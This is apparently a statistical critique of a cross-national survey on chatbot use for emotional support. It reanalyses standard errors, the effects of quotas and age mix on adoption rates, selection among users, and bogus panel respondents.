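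Ten answers from one person contain less information than single answers from ten people, because someone who trusts a chatbot tends to agree with all ten statements. If a person's answers correlate at .50 on average, as the follow-up's figures roughly imply, the true variance of an estimate is 1 + 9 × .50, or 5.5, times the model's figure. Standard errors should then be about 2.3 times as large. The table shows how this rough correction changes some of the results for trust and privacy. It gives each estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant.

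| Group and comparison | As published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest social standing (10), against 7 | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| Single, against married or partnered | −7.5 | −3.2 |
| No religion, against Christian | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 25–34 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Women, against men | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| Master's degree, against bachelor's | −2.3 | −1.0 |

After this correction, the small differences by gender and education disappear, and the larger ones remain. The national differences do not depend on the correction, because the researchers also compared countries using one average score per person.

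### How quotas shaped the adoption rates

The article reports that 59.0 per cent of people in the UK sample had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 20.2 per cent in the French sample. It also describes a quota of 200 people per country with an even gender balance, which almost certainly applied to users rather than to the whole sample. The national samples range from 312 to 940 people, and only the number of users is close to 200 in every country. Users are also split almost evenly between men and women in every country, but non-users are not. In the United States, non-users include 285 women and 112 men.

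Recruiting until there are 200 users doesn't necessarily distort the adoption rate. If one person in five is a user, the company needs about 1,000 people to find 200, and the measured rate is still 20 per cent. This works only if the company invites the same mix of people in every country and keeps all the non-users. But a quota for users gives the company a reason to invite people who are likely to qualify, such as young adults.

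The samples differ greatly in age. People aged 25 to 34 made up 45 per cent of the UK sample and 12 per cent of the French one. The last column of the table shows what each country's overall rate of use would be if its sample had the same age distribution as the French one and its rate within each age group stayed the same.

| Country | Users | Non-users | Reported adoption | Adoption with French age mix |
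|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 184 | 128 | 59.0% | 38% |
| Spain | 200 | 208 | 49.0% | 39% |
| United States | 184 | 401 | 31.5% | 29% |
| Italy | 198 | 480 | 29.2% | 28% |
| Germany | 192 | 590 | 24.6% | 27% |
| Netherlands | 195 | 741 | 20.8% | 23% |
| France | 190 | 750 | 20.2% | 20% |

Age alone accounts for about half of the range between countries, and after adjusting for it, the UK no longer has the highest figure. The adjusted British figure is rough, since only eight people in that sample were aged 18 to 24, but it agrees much better with other evidence than the unadjusted one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a census-matched survey of 2,028 people, in which 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The question also covered companionship and social interaction, so a narrower one might have produced a lower figure.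 Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31 per cent of regular users used these systems for personal and emotional support, which would be a smaller share of the whole population.

Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support can raise a national figure substantially. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

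The quotas also affect the comparison between men and women. The article finds no significant difference in gender between users and non-users across the seven countries combined, but pooling them hides differences between countries. In the American sample, 45 per cent of men were users, compared with 24 per cent of women, while in Italy women were slightly more likely than men to be users. The overall adoption rate of 28.9 per cent is also weighted towards France and the Netherlands, which supplied 40 per cent of the respondents. If every country counted equally, the average would be 33.5 per cent.

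### When only users answer

Chatbot users may differ more from the general population in a country with low adoption than in one with high adoption. Suppose trust in chatbots is distributed identically in two countries, and the most trusting people in each become users. If 20 per cent of people in the first country are users, they will be about 1.4 standard deviations more trusting than the average person there. If 59 per cent of people in the second country are users, they will be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average. A survey of users would then find more trust in the first country, even though the two populations are equally trusting.

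Selection of this kind should have raised the French scores relative to the British ones, but British users scored higher. The gap in trust between the British and French publics could therefore be even larger than the gap between users. But people also take up chatbots for reasons other than trust, and 45 per cent of the users said they had been experimenting out of curiosity. Some people may also have come to trust a chatbot by using it.

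This problem affects a comparison between the United States and Italy less, because about 30 per cent of each sample were users. American users still scored half a point higher than Italian users on trust and privacy (4.14 against 3.63). Different adoption rates therefore cannot explain the whole gap between English-speaking and continental users, though Americans and Italians may have become users for different reasons.

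In the full sample of *From Chatbots to Confidants*, single people were no less likely than married or partnered people to have used AI for emotional support (32.3 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent). The project's website says that single people are less likely to turn to AI for this support, but that claim comes from the model of usage intention, which includes only people who had already done so and therefore doesn't describe the public. Among these users, single people were less enthusiastic about chatbots.

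### Who counted as a user

The whole analysis depends on one yes-or-no question, and some people in online panels say yes to almost anything, often to appear eligible for a survey and collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 Americans trap questions, and 10 per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer notes that the usual checks for rushed or repetitive answers, which Qualtrics also applied here, miss most such respondents.

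False claims of being a user would matter most where there are few real users. If 5 per cent of each national sample had falsely claimed to be users, they would make up 9 per cent of the British users but 25 per cent of the French ones. If these respondents also agreed with most of the statements, they would raise French scores more than British scores. False claims could therefore explain the British lead only if they were far more common in the UK panel. However, 45 of the 184 British users reported a doctorate, compared with two of the 190 French users, which could reflect false answers or the way the company recruited.

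The prompts people shared also raise doubts about the question. The researchers invited users to paste their most recent message seeking emotional support, and 731 responded. Only 267 of the responses were about mental wellbeing or relationships. Another 213 were filler text or refusals, 158 were about productivity or general knowledge, and 93 were about physical health. Some people may have preferred to share a less private message. Others may have counted themselves as users even though they mostly asked about other things.

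### Which findings hold up

Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the samples differ in age, education and social standing, and that panel members may differ from the public in digital literacy. They add that people may understand "emotional support" differently across languages, and that response styles may distort comparisons between countries. All seven countries are Western. The paper's list of limitations does not include measurement invariance or the effect of different adoption rates on users' scores.

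The relation between age and use is the most reliable finding, because it does not depend on the attitude scales. In every country, more than half of people aged 25 to 34 were users, compared with fewer than one in ten of those 65 or over. Panels of internet users probably overstate the rates for older people, which would make the true difference larger.

The higher scores in the UK and the United States are also too large to be due to chance, but they only show how users in these panels answered. They could reflect real differences in trust, the translations, better chatbots in English or the way Qualtrics recruited users. The Netherlands' last place is less certain because Italy's score is so close.

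People who placed themselves at the top of a ten-step ladder of social standing gave much more favourable answers than others, and the difference remains clear after correcting for repeated answers. They averaged 4.32 for trust and privacy, compared with 3.69 for people on the seventh step. The researchers call social standing the strongest demographic predictor. But some of the 86 people in this group may choose the highest option on any scale, including the ladder.
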